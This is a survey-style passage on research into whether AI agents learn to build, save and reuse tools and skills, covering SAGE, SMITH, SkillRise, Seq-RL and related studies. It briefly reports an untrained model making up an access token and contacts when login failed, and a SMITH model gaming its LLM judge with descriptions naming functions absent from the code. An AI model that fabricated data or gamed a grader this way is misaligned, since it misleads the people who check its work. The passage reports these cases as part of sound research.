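Simpler experiments suggest that linking the rewards might not be enough. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs. Trying an unfamiliar option may reduce reward now but can reveal a better choice for later. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small Qwen models to maximize reward over 50 choices in such problems, then tested them over 300.

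Training a model with 7 billion parameters directly on rewards raised its average reward from 0.79 to 1.01 per choice. The model also became greedier, choosing the option with the best rewards so far 92% of the time, up from 65%. In 3 of 64 test runs, the trained model never chose the truly best option in the second half of the run. The same thing happened in none of the untrained model's runs, in 6 runs of a model trained to imitate a standard exploration algorithm, and in 3 runs of the algorithm itself. These counts are small, but the models did become greedier under training that counted later rewards. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of assigning credit to early choices and the rarity of useful exploration in the training data.

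Bandit training doesn't always have this effect. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that it made Google's Gemma2 models explore more. Before training, even their larger models tried only about 65% of the ten options over 50 choices. The Qwen model started out much less greedy, choosing the option that looked best in only 49% of its first 50 choices, so training may have corrected opposite faults in the two models. Schmied and colleagues also found a gap between reasoning and action similar to the one in AllocBench. Their models gave a correct rationale 87% of the time, but still took the greedy action in 64% of those cases.

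Some evidence favours linked rewards. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents for reward across several attempts at the same problem. In Minesweeper, these agents kept more varied behaviour and succeeded more often than agents trained on single attempts. That supports the idea that separate rewards discourage exploration, but the agents were gathering information, so the result may not carry over to building tools.

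### Building only when the current problem needs it

Agents may not build tools often enough when they can manage without them. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) made tools optional in two settings. In the first, an agent has to open a set of locked doors. It can search the doors for keys one at a time, or assemble a machine that produces whichever key it needs. Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Haiku 4.5 but succeeded more often overall.

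In the second setting, the agent solves a long division problem and has access to several tools with meaningless names, one of which returns the answer. The smallest model in the Qwen3.5 family, with 2 billion parameters, found the useful tool 29% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model found it only 2% of the time. The larger model had little need for the tool, since it solved 157 of 180 problems by hand. It was able to search for the tool, and found it 60% of the time when the prompt mentioned that one of the tools could solve the problem.

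Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues regard the larger models' reluctance as a weakness, because working by hand becomes impractical as problems get harder. For a single division problem, though, working by hand is often the better choice, and the test included no later problems to justify the search. This result and AllocBench's are both consistent with models turning to a tool mainly when the current problem seems to require one. Such models would build too readily when tools are scarce and too rarely when a small investment now would save a lot of work later.

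### Libraries that agents rarely use again

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024), an earlier study of skill libraries, found little direct reuse in two systems designed to build up reusable knowledge. LEGO-Prover, which writes computer-checked proofs, had collected more than 20,000 lemmas (small proved results that can help in larger proofs), but only one appeared word for word in the solutions to two different problems, and none appeared in three. TroVE, which writes Python functions to solve mathematics problems, used a library function in a correct solution only three times in 3,201 questions. Those functions tested whether a number was prime or a perfect square.

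Preventing reuse did little harm. In a test of LEGO-Prover on 12 problems, the version that couldn't share lemmas between problems solved one fewer. TroVE improved in three of the four subjects tested when it couldn't use its library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attribute the systems' success mainly to repeated attempts and self-correction. They also suspect that the mathematics problems offered few chances for reuse, because the problems vary so much and standard software already covers what they have in common.

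Follow-up work strengthened the finding. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si found no direct reuse by LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. LEGO-Prover also used roughly 6 to 14 times as much compute per attempt as a simpler method without a library, and its advantage disappeared when both had the same compute budget. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) reported a similar result for TroVE. Given as many attempts as TroVE, the plain model solved 24% of the problems, compared with the 22% originally reported for TroVE.

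A skill may not be worth writing even if the agent reuses it. On one subset of tasks in *EvoClawBench* (2026), runs that reused self-written skills cost no less than runs without them, so no amount of reuse could recover the cost of writing the skills. In one of the paper's checks, giving the agent an empty skill file improved the score by almost 20 points, so a gain after adding a library isn't proof that its contents helped.

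Newer models can build libraries that they use repeatedly. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control robots and saved useful code as skills for later tasks. In the first half of the hardest group of simulated tasks, Claude Opus 5 used 202 different skills 660 times in total. One skill, for gripping an object by its rim, appeared in 66 later programs. General routines for gripping and movement were useful in later tasks, but most solutions to particular tasks were not. Gemini-3.6-flash, a weaker model, used most of its saved skills only once.

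GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in AllocBench, chose poorly what to save in its library. It succeeded on 46.9% of the hardest tasks with no library and 42.4% with its own, which held mostly recipes for locating objects and few checks on whether a grip had worked. When Wang and colleagues gave it the library Opus 5 had built, its success rate rose to 60.6%.

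## Training that rewards reusable tools directly

GPT-5.6 Sol controlled robots much better with Opus 5's library than with its own, so a model that can use good tools may still be poor at making them. One remedy is to base part of the reward on the tools themselves. SAGE does this with a bonus for reuse, and SMITH does it with test questions.

### How SAGE works

In SAGE, which Wang and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the agent makes its tools while it works, whereas Voyager and similar systems save a program only after the whole task is done. Wang and colleagues made this change because a separate step for writing tools lengthens an already long conversation, and because switching between one format for solving tasks and another for recording skills might make both harder to learn.

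At the start of a task, the system puts any functions from the library into the prompt. The agent can then call one of them, call an app directly, or write a new function and call it immediately. If a function fails, the agent rewrites it and tries again. Once the function runs, it goes into the library for the next task.

An ordinary agent logs in to Spotify, for example, by looking up the user's password and passing it to the login command. SAGE's agent instead writes a function that takes an email address, looks up the password and logs in. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three, with similar instructions but different simulated users, so a function that contained one user's password would be useless on the next task.

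In the earlier messaging example, the trained agent wrote five functions on the first task to log in to the phone, find contacts by relationship, log in to the payment app, check who had an account and send the messages. On the second task, it called the same five functions in order and succeeded. Before training, the same model failed to log in to the phone on the first task, so it made up an access token and some contacts. The system saved its login function anyway because the code had run, and on the second task the model soon began writing a corrected version.

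Some of the agent's tool-writing behavior comes from the prompt rather than from training. The prompt instructs the agent to write a new function whenever no saved one fits, to use general names and to replace fixed values with parameters, so the agent doesn't have to discover that reusable code is worth writing. The prompt also forbids a function from calling other saved functions, so the agent can't combine small tools into larger ones as Voyager's agent did.

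### Why imitation came first

Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that could barely use the library. It completed 30.7% of individual tasks with the SAGE prompt, compared with 39.2% when it worked as usual without a library. After reinforcement learning, it completed all three tasks in only 25.6% of scenarios. The reuse bonus has little to reinforce when a model struggles to write working functions.

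They therefore first trained the model to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2. Claude worked through the training scenarios with a library and had up to ten tries per task, and the researchers kept the scenarios in which at least the first two tasks succeeded. This produced 1,129 examples. After imitation alone, the model completed 41.7% of scenarios, close to the 41.1% that Claude achieved without a library. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's score to 60.7%.

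Examples from a stronger model helped but weren't essential. SAGE reached 53.6% when the model started by imitating examples it had generated itself, and 55.3% when it started with ordinary reinforcement learning in the same function-writing format with an empty library. Much of the model's initial weakness apparently came from a lack of practice with the format.

### What the library added

The main test has 168 tasks in 56 scenarios. The figures are averages over three runs.

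| Training and test | Tasks completed | Scenarios fully solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Imitation, then GRPO, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, with library | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| SAGE, library emptied | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |

SAGE fully solved 8.9 percentage points more scenarios than ordinary GRPO, with 26% fewer steps and 59% fewer tokens. But GRPO that began from the same imitation-trained model (second row) used even fewer tokens than SAGE, and only slightly more steps, so most of the token saving doesn't depend on a library. Imitating Claude evidently made the model much more concise. It didn't make GRPO any better at completing whole scenarios, so the gain in success seems to come from SAGE.

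Emptying the trained model's library measures the value of the saved functions more cleanly. With the functions, the agent took about a quarter fewer steps and wrote about a quarter fewer tokens. The share of scenarios it fully solved was 5.9 percentage points higher, or about three more out of 56. The share of individual tasks it completed was almost the same, with about one more out of 168.

These two results are compatible if the library mostly made outcomes within a scenario more alike. A function saved from the first task can help the agent complete the other two, or cause it to fail them if the function is faulty. So the saved functions made the agent quicker and more consistent, but hardly increased the number of tasks it could do.

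A harder test set includes tasks that need Amazon and Gmail, two apps absent from the training tasks. SAGE fully solved 32.4% of the scenarios in this set, compared with 26.9% for GRPO, and completed 50.1% of the individual tasks, compared with 40.7%. The agent can evidently write useful functions for unfamiliar apps. But Wang and colleagues emptied the library only on the main test, so it isn't clear how much of the gain on the harder set came from reuse.

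The trained model also wrote fewer functions than the original model and used more of them. When it used one, the task succeeded more than twice as often. It may have become more selective about what to write, or it may have needed fewer attempts to get each function right, since the original model often wrote several versions of the same one.

### Finding the right function

In the main test, the system used labels to identify tasks from the same scenario, so the agent saw only functions from closely related tasks. A real assistant would have to search for relevant functions, and Wang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

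Matching tasks by the word pairs in their instructions worked almost as well as using the labels, with the agent fully solving 60.1% of scenarios. This is unsurprising because tasks in the same AppWorld scenario have very similar, sometimes identical, wording. With matching by meaning, the agent fully solved 59.5% of scenarios. It could usually reuse functions from a different scenario on the first task, which reduced the average to 11.8 steps but slightly lowered the share of tasks completed, to 69.6%.

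The third method searched the functions and offered the agent the five that seemed most relevant. With it, the agent fully solved 56.0% of scenarios, slightly more than with an empty library, but completed only 66.3% of tasks, about five percentage points fewer than with an empty library. This method depends least on tasks being worded similarly, so its results are probably the best indication of how the library would perform in a varied workload. The trained agent reused functions well when it was given the right ones, but a plausible and slightly wrong selection did more harm than good.

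### Whether the bonus was necessary

The version of SAGE with the reuse bonus fully solved 60.7% of scenarios. The version with task rewards alone solved 55.4%, and the one with a bonus whenever both tasks succeeded solved 56.6%.

The reuse bonus made the agent write more functions and use them more often, but tasks in which it used a saved function succeeded at a similar rate under all three rewards. The bonus for completing both tasks led to less reuse than task rewards alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training the agent often completed both tasks without reusing anything, and that the bonus therefore reinforced working without the library.

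The differences are somewhat less certain than they look, because each average comes from three tests of one trained model and doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Still, the advantage of the reuse bonus fits the earlier calculation of what each reward favours.

Training on all three tasks in a scenario instead of two didn't help. The share of scenarios fully solved fell to 54.8%, and the average task took 2,585 tokens. In AppWorld the agent writes most of the relevant functions on the first task, so the extra task mainly gives it more practice at using them, even though having more future tasks should make a good function more valuable. By the third task, the attempts in a group also start with quite different libraries, which makes comparisons between them noisier.

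### How SMITH works

SMITH separates toolmaking from any particular job. Tam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a much smaller model than SAGE's, on 13 families of puzzles and calculations. Half of each training batch is the function-writing exercise described earlier, and in the other half the model has to answer a question using a function from a shared pool.

The test questions are much harder than the examples. For polynomial equations, the examples have degree one or two and the test equations have degree three to five. A function that applies the quadratic formula solves all the examples but fails the test, while one that calls a general equation solver passes. For the Tower of Hanoi, the examples have three disks and the test puzzles have five.

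Any function that answers at least one of its 16 test questions enters the pool, which keeps up to 20 functions per family and discards the weakest when full. When the model practises using tools, it sees descriptions of one relevant function and two irrelevant ones, and must choose the relevant one and supply the right inputs. The same model also writes the descriptions, so it learns what makes a function easy to call both by writing descriptions and by using them.

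In an early version of the training, a separate language model judged the quality of each function, and its instructions favoured code divided into well-named parts. Functions with several helper parts also did well on the test questions. After a few updates, the model being trained was writing elaborate groups of functions whose description named a function that wasn't in the code. The share of attempts with this mismatch rose from 2.6% to 23.9% in a single step. The judge had only halved its score for a mismatch, so Tam and colleagues changed the penalty to remove the whole score. Rewarding tools directly requires someone to define a good tool, and the model may learn to write code that only looks like one.

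### New families, tables and images

Tam and colleagues tested the trained model on ten families it had not practised, including calendar arithmetic, anagrams and syllogisms. They also tested it on two quite different benchmarks. TabMWP-Hard contains questions about tables that the researchers had padded with hundreds or thousands of irrelevant rows, and GQA contains questions about photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

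| Who writes the tool | Practised families | New families | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 4B model, prompted as in Cai and colleagues | 77.6 | 58.3 | 19.7 | 35.0 |
| Same 4B model with CRAFT, a more elaborate prompting system | 74.1 | 76.5 | 30.0 | 21.9 |
| 30B model, prompted as in Cai and colleagues | 74.0 | 74.1 | 0.7 | 29.8 |
| 4B model trained to imitate GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 65.8 | 7.1 | 56.0 |
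| SMITH, 4B model | 85.2 | 79.9 | 40.4 | 42.6 |

On the new families, SMITH scored 21.6 points higher than the same model with simple prompting. The more elaborate CRAFT came within 3.4 points of SMITH and beat it on new games and arithmetic, so training wasn't the only way to get good functions from this model. With training, though, a simple procedure was enough, and SMITH wrote only about 100 tokens per question, compared with CRAFT's 418.

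Imitating GPT-4.1 gave good results on practised families but much weaker ones on new families. Learning from whether a function worked seems to have taught the model something more general than copying GPT-4.1's code did. Most of the improvement on new families came from the reward for building functions. In a separate set of comparisons, the model scored 47.0% on new families before training, 68.8% when trained only to write functions, and 78.3% with the full method.

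In the image tests, the model never saw a photograph. Tam and colleagues gave it ready-made functions for finding objects, answering questions about an image and cropping it, and the model wrote code that combined them. They then used 100 validation questions to choose the best of ten candidates. This tests whether the model can combine supplied functions for an unfamiliar purpose, which is a useful skill, but it isn't evidence that training on puzzles taught the model to interpret images.

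It is also unclear which part of the training helped with tables. A version that tested each function on one question instead of 16 did worse on new families (73.9%) but better on tables (46.8%). Testing on 16 questions apparently encourages functions that work across a family of puzzles, but not necessarily whatever the tables require.

### Tools in other hands

If a function works only for the model that wrote it, the description may contain a private convention that happened to develop between the two halves of training. Tam and colleagues tested for this by giving SMITH's functions to other models.

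Without tools, LFM2.5-350M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as SMITH's model, correctly answered 11.6% of the questions from new families. It answered 23.4% with functions from the untrained 4B model and 42.9% with SMITH's functions, close to the 41.5% it reached with functions from a 30B model. The functions barely helped it on tables and images, where it stayed below 5%. A small model still has to understand the question well enough to call the function correctly.

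Larger models benefited too. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 70.2% over 25 task families with functions it wrote itself and 76.6% with SMITH's. More than half of that gain came from the 13 families SMITH had trained on. On new families, the average rose only from 71.9% to 74.5%. The largest gain was on tables, where the score rose from 0.7% to 38.8%.

### What SAGE and SMITH show about transfer

SAGE's functions transfer to tasks of nearly the same form, with a different user or group of contacts. The evidence that they help across scenarios is much weaker, as the search experiments show. The model's ability to write new functions does carry over to unfamiliar apps.

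SMITH provides stronger evidence for that ability, because its test families and benchmarks differ more from its training. For each new family, the model sees a few solved examples and writes a new function, rather than applying, say, a greatest common divisor function to syllogisms. Within a family, the functions transfer from easy questions to hard ones and from one model to another. The results from both methods therefore suggest that models can learn a fairly general skill of writing reusable code, though each tool remains narrow.

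Neither experiment required the model to decide whether a tool was worth building. SMITH's prompt always requires one, and in SAGE's training the second task always resembles the first, so a general function almost always has a use. To teach a model when not to build a tool, the training would have to include tasks that never recur and a penalty for unnecessary tools.

The rewards also directly reinforce the behaviour that the researchers hoped to see, because the agent receives points for reusing its functions. This isn't a problem if the aim is an agent that writes good tools, but the results are little evidence of whether an agent would learn to build them as a means to some other goal, particularly in a workspace where the prompt doesn't mention functions.

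### Variants that train written skills

Three systems use written advice instead of code, and they differ mainly in who writes the advice and how the writer is rewarded. In *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, studies successes and failures and writes skills as short principles, such as checking that the first of two objects is secure before looking for the second. The agent learns only to use these skills, through ordinary task rewards. The library grew from 55 skills to 100 during training.

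SkillRL's agent succeeded on 89.9% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. Xia and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the skills, but their agent had also imitated demonstrations from o3 before reinforcement learning. Without that stage, it succeeded on only 65.2% of tasks, less than plain GRPO. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the skill library and how much from the demonstrations.

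In *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a single model searches for a skill, uses it and writes a new one afterwards. The reward for writing a skill is the result of the task just completed minus the best past record among the skills the model had retrieved. If that record is 0.7, a success gives a reward of 0.3 and a failure gives −0.7. The model succeeded on 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.9% for a version without a skill library.

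Shi and colleagues use this measure because a new skill's effect on future tasks isn't yet known when the model writes it. SAGE avoids this problem by running the next task before calculating the reward. Skill1's formula gives a vague skill and an excellent one the same reward if the agent wrote them after equally successful attempts with the same skills available. It favours writing a skill after an unusually good result, regardless of what the skill says. Removing this reward lowered success by only 2.6 points, to 94.9%.

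Skill-α, described in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Piao and colleagues, 2026), checks whether edits to a skill document improve performance. It trains an 8B model to edit the document for GPT-4o, whose weights stay fixed. The editor can add, correct, merge or remove material, or leave the document unchanged. GPT-4o then attempts the same task with the old document and the new one, and an edit earns a reward only if the new document leads to a better score. Leaving the document unchanged earns the reward if none of the other sampled edits would have improved the score.

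This comparison addresses the weakness in SAGE's bonus, which can reward tools that don't help. It also means that doing nothing can be the correct choice. Shen and colleagues report that their method beat the best competing skill-writing method by 6.7 points on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On a function-calling benchmark not used in training, it was the only method whose skills consistently improved the worker's results compared with having no skills.

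## Training that rewards only success along the sequence

SAGE and SMITH reward working tools, so it isn't surprising that their models learn to write them. Researchers can instead score only how well the agent does each task and see whether it begins to prepare for later tasks because doing so raises its scores. SkillRise, Connect the Dots and Seq-RL, which appeared between June and November 2026, all take this approach. SkillRise and Connect the Dots prompt the model after each task to write something down for the next one, while Seq-RL doesn't prompt the agent to leave notes or scripts behind.

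### Rewriting a skill document after every task

In SkillRise, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on sequences of three related tasks, such as shopping requests in one product category, ordered from simple to complex. The agent starts with an empty skill document, rewrites it after each task, and carries only that document to the next task. For each rewrite, the agent sees the old version, a record of the attempt and the outcome.

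In one training run in ALFWorld, the household simulation, the agent's first task was to put two spray bottles in a cabinet. It placed only one and failed, then wrote a workflow that ended with an instruction to repeat the steps for each object. On the next task, it put two pepper shakers in a cabinet and succeeded. In another run, the agent had to open a microwave before putting a tomato inside, and afterwards it added a rule about opening closed containers. Lu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, since the agent might have placed both pepper shakers without the workflow.

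The rules are general partly because the prompt requires a document that will help with later tasks in the same family and that uses general terms in place of particular objects and locations. Under the prompt, the agent should also leave the document almost unchanged if the attempt revealed little. So although the reward depends only on success, the agent doesn't have to discover that notes are useful.

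The table gives success rates on 128 held-out tasks from each of three benchmarks. GiGPO, the strongest method that Lu and colleagues compared, is a form of single-task RL that assigns credit more finely within an attempt.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.7% | 75.8% | 42.2% |
| GiGPO | 83.6% | 77.3% | 46.1% |
| SkillRise | 85.9% | 84.4% | 54.6% |

On first attempts, SkillRise leads GiGPO by 2.3, 7.1 and 8.5 percentage points. These attempts begin with an empty skill document, so the agent has nothing to reuse and the gains must come from changes in the model's weights. Lu and colleagues similarly argue that practice on related tasks helps the model absorb the routines those tasks share.

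Task variety may also have helped SkillRise. Every method made 384 attempts per update, but SkillRise spread them over 48 different tasks, while the single-task methods made 24 attempts at each of 16 tasks. Another comparison, on ALFWorld, supports this explanation. By the end of training, SkillRise scored more than six points above GRPO but only about three points above a version that practised the same sequences without carrying anything between tasks. Roughly half of SkillRise's advantage over GRPO therefore didn't depend on the document.

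Lu and colleagues tested whether the document becomes more useful over time by arranging the same 128 ALFWorld tasks into sequences of different lengths. SkillRise's success rate rose from 83.6% in sequences of two to 87.5% in sequences of six, while the other methods showed no sustained improvement. The rise is weak evidence that the agent kept improving its document, because it amounts to five more tasks solved (112 instead of 107), and the agent had solved 110 on first attempts with no document.

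Repeated attempts at the same task give a clearer result, at least in WebShop, where the document helped a great deal. SkillRise, which can revise its document between attempts, solved 96.1% of the shopping tasks within three attempts, compared with 84.4% on the first. GiGPO, which has no document to carry forward, rose only from 77.3% to 80.5%. The document had no obvious effect in ALFWorld, where the two extra attempts added 6.3 points for SkillRise and 5.5 for GiGPO, or in ScienceWorld, where they added 6.4 and 9.4.

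### Hidden rules that make notes necessary

An agent can solve any of SkillRise's tasks without help from the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues warn that training on such tasks might turn into single-task RL, because an agent that does each task well from scratch already earns the highest reward. For Connect the Dots, they built environments in which an agent cannot do each task well from scratch.

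In FrozenLake-Obscure, the game described earlier, four buttons move the agent across a frozen lake in unknown directions. If the agent starts with holes on three sides, its first move fails 75% of the time, however well it plays. It can avoid this risk only by learning what the buttons do from an earlier task. In a second game, Alchemy-Random, the agent combines elements with invented names to make a target element. The recipes stay the same within each environment but change between environments, so a good hint lists the combinations that worked and those that failed.

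Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of four frozen-lake tasks. Training raised success on the first task from about 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from about 28% to 76%. The first task has no hint, so its improvement comes from better play, including working out some of the buttons during the task. The gap between the first and fourth tasks grew from 10 percentage points to 31, reflecting some mix of more informative play on the early tasks, better hints and better use of them. The pattern was similar on larger maps and in sequences of eight tasks.

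The agent carries forward only a text hint, not a program it can run. One hint recorded that the first button moved right, the second up, the third down and the fourth left, and gave general advice about planning a safe path. The game's instructions mention that information the agent gathers may help with similar tasks later. The frozen lake results show that reward from later tasks can improve an agent's information-gathering and note-taking when the setup already provides for both.

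Chen and colleagues then moved to a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and three simulated science and engineering domains. The agent had to infer the equation behind a physical system, steer a system with unknown parameters, or cross a grid in which each cell had a hidden cost. Before training, the model did worse on later grid tasks than on the first, apparently because the partly revealed map and the model's own hint hindered it. After training, it did better on the later tasks and roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max in all three domains. That comparison favours the trained model, because it had practised in these domains and Qwen3.8-Max ran at low reasoning effort.

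Hidden rules don't guarantee that a model learns to consult its notes. Chen and colleagues show why with a small example. An agent sees one of two situations and chooses between two actions. Action 1 earns 0.6 in the first situation and 0.4 in the second, and action 2 earns the reverse. If the first situation occurs with probability ρ, an agent that always takes action 1 earns

0.6ρ + 0.4(1 − ρ) = 0.4 + 0.2ρ

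on average, while an agent that responds to the situation earns 0.6. When ρ is 0.5, always taking action 1 earns 0.5, the same as choosing at random. When ρ is 0.8, it earns 0.56, which is more than half of the possible improvement over chance. In simulations with ρ at 0.8, the agent came to prefer action 1 in both situations and still did so after 800,000 updates. With a penalty on large weights, agents trained at 0.7 or above settled on that preference.

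Similar arithmetic should apply to tools. If building a tool were the right choice in 80% of training sequences, a model could earn most of the available reward by building one every time. Learning when a tool isn't worth the effort would add little reward, so a few sequences without any reuse would probably not be enough to teach the model this.

### Transfer to new rules and new games

The Qwen3-8B model trained only on the frozen lake also improved in Alchemy-Random and in TerminalSimulator, where the agent moves and unpacks files on simulated computers. But in the terminal tasks, it did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on early ones. Chen and colleagues think the tasks had too little in common for a hint to help. One hint recommended copying files with the scp command and unpacking them with unzip, which a language model probably doesn't need experience to learn. When the agent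 repeated the same terminal task, its later attempts went better.

So the training made the model better at terminal tasks, but not because it carried anything from one task to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest that practice at updating its picture of an environment between tasks also helps the model within a single task, but they caution that the cause still needs investigation.

Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, tested transfer more systematically, using text games in which ten successive tasks share a hidden pattern. In number guessing, for example, the agent looks for a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer always comes from the same small set. An agent that notices this can try those numbers first instead of narrowing the range from scratch. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-8B on separate games and another on whole sequences, using the sum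 of the rewards from all the tasks in a sequence. Training on summed rewards worked here, although it had failed for Chen and colleagues on the frozen lake. In number guessing, the sequence-trained model scored 5.78 over ten tasks, compared with 3.36 for the model trained on separate games and 2.23 for the original.

The advantage largely survived a change of hidden pattern. With patterns that the models had not practised, the sequence-trained model scored more than the single-task one in five of six games, and 26% more on average. Transfer to new games was much weaker. When Mittal and colleagues trained a model on three games and tested it on a fourth, it scored 14% more than the original model on average. In number guessing it scored 3.57, compared with 7.92 for a model that had practised number guessing along with the other games. The model without that practice also did slightly worse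 on the last number than on the first, so it wasn't exploiting the repeated answers. They did not include a single-task model in this test, so some of the 14% gain could come from better play in general.

### Training inside a long session

Seq-RL uses ordinary assistant tasks with no hidden pattern and no separate phase for writing notes. Froger and colleagues wanted the model to practise with a long history behind it, but repeating sequences of up to 50 tasks for every training attempt would have been too expensive. They therefore started each attempt from a frozen session of roughly 100,000 tokens and trained only on the six tasks that followed. These histories have realistic flaws. The original model, Muse Glimmer-30B, had succeeded at only about a quarter of the tasks in them, and some included one or two summaries that may have lost details.

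Single-task RL used the same 9,600 training tasks as Seq-RL but ran each in a fresh session. Its average reward rose 3%, from 0.537 to 0.555, while Seq-RL's rose 91%, from 0.232 to 0.443. The percentages exaggerate the difference because Seq-RL started so much lower, and its reward never reached single-task RL's starting level. Seq-RL started lower because the model did far worse on the same tasks when they followed a long, error-filled history, which left much more for training to correct.

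Froger and colleagues trained versions with parts of the procedure removed to find out which part mattered. The table shows success rates in task sequences, and the last column gives the sequential gap on SWE-Bench Pro, which was not used in training.

| Training | Saved history | Six-task sequence | Downstream credit | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-Bench Pro gap (points) |
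|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 87.9% | 84.4% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single-task RL | No | No | No | 87.9% | 82.1% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single-task RL after a saved history | Yes | No | No | 92.1% | 85.1% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Seq-RL without a saved history | No | Yes | Yes | 90.1% | 85.1% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL without downstream credit | Yes | Yes | No | 90.1% | 84.6% | 39.1% | Not reported |
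| Seq-RL | Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.5% | 86.3% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Seq-RL's gains transferred to SWE-Bench Pro, although its training tasks involved no software repair and ran in a different harness. Seq-RL raised the success rate in sequences by 16.4 points and improved on the original model in all 11 software projects, by 2.5 to 27.5 points.

The gain came largely from keeping up work that the original model had begun to neglect. On separate repairs, the original model wrote 19,600 tokens per task and spent 3.8 turns on testing. In a sequence, it wrote 3,800 tokens and spent 1.1 turns on testing, and it increasingly submitted no change to the code. Those empty submissions accounted for roughly 30% of the decline in success over a sequence. The Seq-RL model also worked less in sequences, but it still wrote 8,700 tokens and spent 2.7 turns on testing. It had learned to keep up more of its effort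 as the session grew longer, which is useful but quite different from building something for later tasks.

### The saved history did most of the work

Single-task RL after a saved history came within 0.4 to 1.2 points of full Seq-RL on all three tests, reproducing nearly all of Seq-RL's improvement in accuracy. Each training attempt ended after one task, so nothing the agent left in the workspace could affect its reward. Training could therefore teach it to cope with an old session but not to prepare for the next task.

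Training on six-task sequences also helped when there was no saved history. It raised success on SWE-Bench Pro to 36.9%, compared with 24.4% for ordinary single-task RL, probably partly because the agent builds up its own history over the six tasks and so gets some of the same practice.

When a saved history was already present, training on sequences with downstream credit mainly reduced effort. Full Seq-RL used 21 to 41% fewer output tokens and 18 to 36% fewer turns than single-task RL after a saved history. The reward contains no penalty for length, so the cause isn't obvious. Rambling on the first task leaves a longer, more cluttered conversation for the next five, and downstream credit could discourage that. But the experiment that removed downstream credit covered only accuracy and the course of training, so it can't confirm this explanation.

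### The small effect of downstream credit

Downstream credit is the part of Seq-RL that could directly reward building a tool for later. Removing it lowered success by 2.4 points on GAIA2 Search, 1.7 on GAIA2 Execution and 2.9 on SWE-Bench Pro. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on each test, and Froger and colleagues call this limited evidence. Each version was trained only once, so the intervals reflect only the choice of test tasks, and repeating the training could easily give somewhat different numbers.

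Another comparison in the same table makes a large effect from downstream credit less likely. Without that credit, the model that practised six-task sequences scored 2.0, 0.5 and 2.2 points below the one that practised single tasks after the same kind of history. With it, the sequence model scored slightly above the single-task model. Differences this small could all be due to chance, so the results are consistent with either a modest benefit from downstream credit or none.

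The credit seemed to affect training. Without it, the average reward stopped rising earlier and the model's outputs became less varied after about two of the three passes through the data, while with it the reward kept rising and the outputs became more varied near the end. More varied outputs could improve accuracy even if the model never learned to prepare for later tasks, because a model that keeps trying different approaches can keep finding better ones.

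### Why the trained model runs more Python

The Seq-RL model used Python far more often than the original. The table gives the share of GAIA2 runs in which each model called Python at least once.

| Model | Search, separate | Search, in sequence | Execution, separate | Execution, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.6% | 67.0% | 12.1% | 23.4% |
| Single-task RL | 43.9% | 83.9% | 17.3% | 47.2% |
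| Seq-RL | 80.3% | 96.1% | 37.8% | 76.4% |

Some of this increase in Python use comes from learning that Python helps with the task at hand, rather than from learning to invest in scripts. Single-task RL also raised Python use, doubling the original model's rate on Execution sequences, even though every training task began in a fresh session and no script could help with another task.

Seq-RL raised the rate much further, even on separate tasks. An agent that wrote scripts only for later tasks would have no reason to write more of them in a workspace about to be deleted. However, the model cannot be sure whether more tasks will follow, so it might carry a habit of preparation into separate tasks. A simpler possibility is that training in crowded sessions taught it to process data with code, which keeps raw records out of the conversation. Froger and colleagues also observed the model using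 scripts to recompute answers from current data instead of relying on memory, which is a sensible precaution in an old session and benefits the current task.

The figures don't settle the question because, like the earlier ones for frontier models, they don't separate new scripts from old ones. Froger and colleagues also published no Python figures for the version without downstream credit, or for the versions with only the saved history or only the six-task sequence. The extra scripting could come from any of these three features, so it can't be attributed to downstream credit in particular. A useful follow-up would rerun the existing models and count how often agents call a script from an earlier task.

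### Leaving useful experience and making use of it

Training on sequences can make an agent better at using what earlier tasks left behind, at leaving something useful for later tasks, or at both. To measure these separately, Mittal and colleagues had one agent play the first few games of a sequence and another inherit the conversation and play the rest. They varied only the first agent to measure the value of the history it left, and only the second to measure how well different agents used the same history.

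In number guessing, the switch came after two, four, six or eight of the ten tasks. Later reward was 0.7% to 17.4% higher with a history from the sequence-trained agent than with one from the single-task agent. Given the same history, the sequence-trained agent earned 13% to 30% more than the single-task agent. At every switch point, more of the sequence-trained agent's gain came from its skill at using a history than from its skill at producing one. The balance differed in some of the other games.

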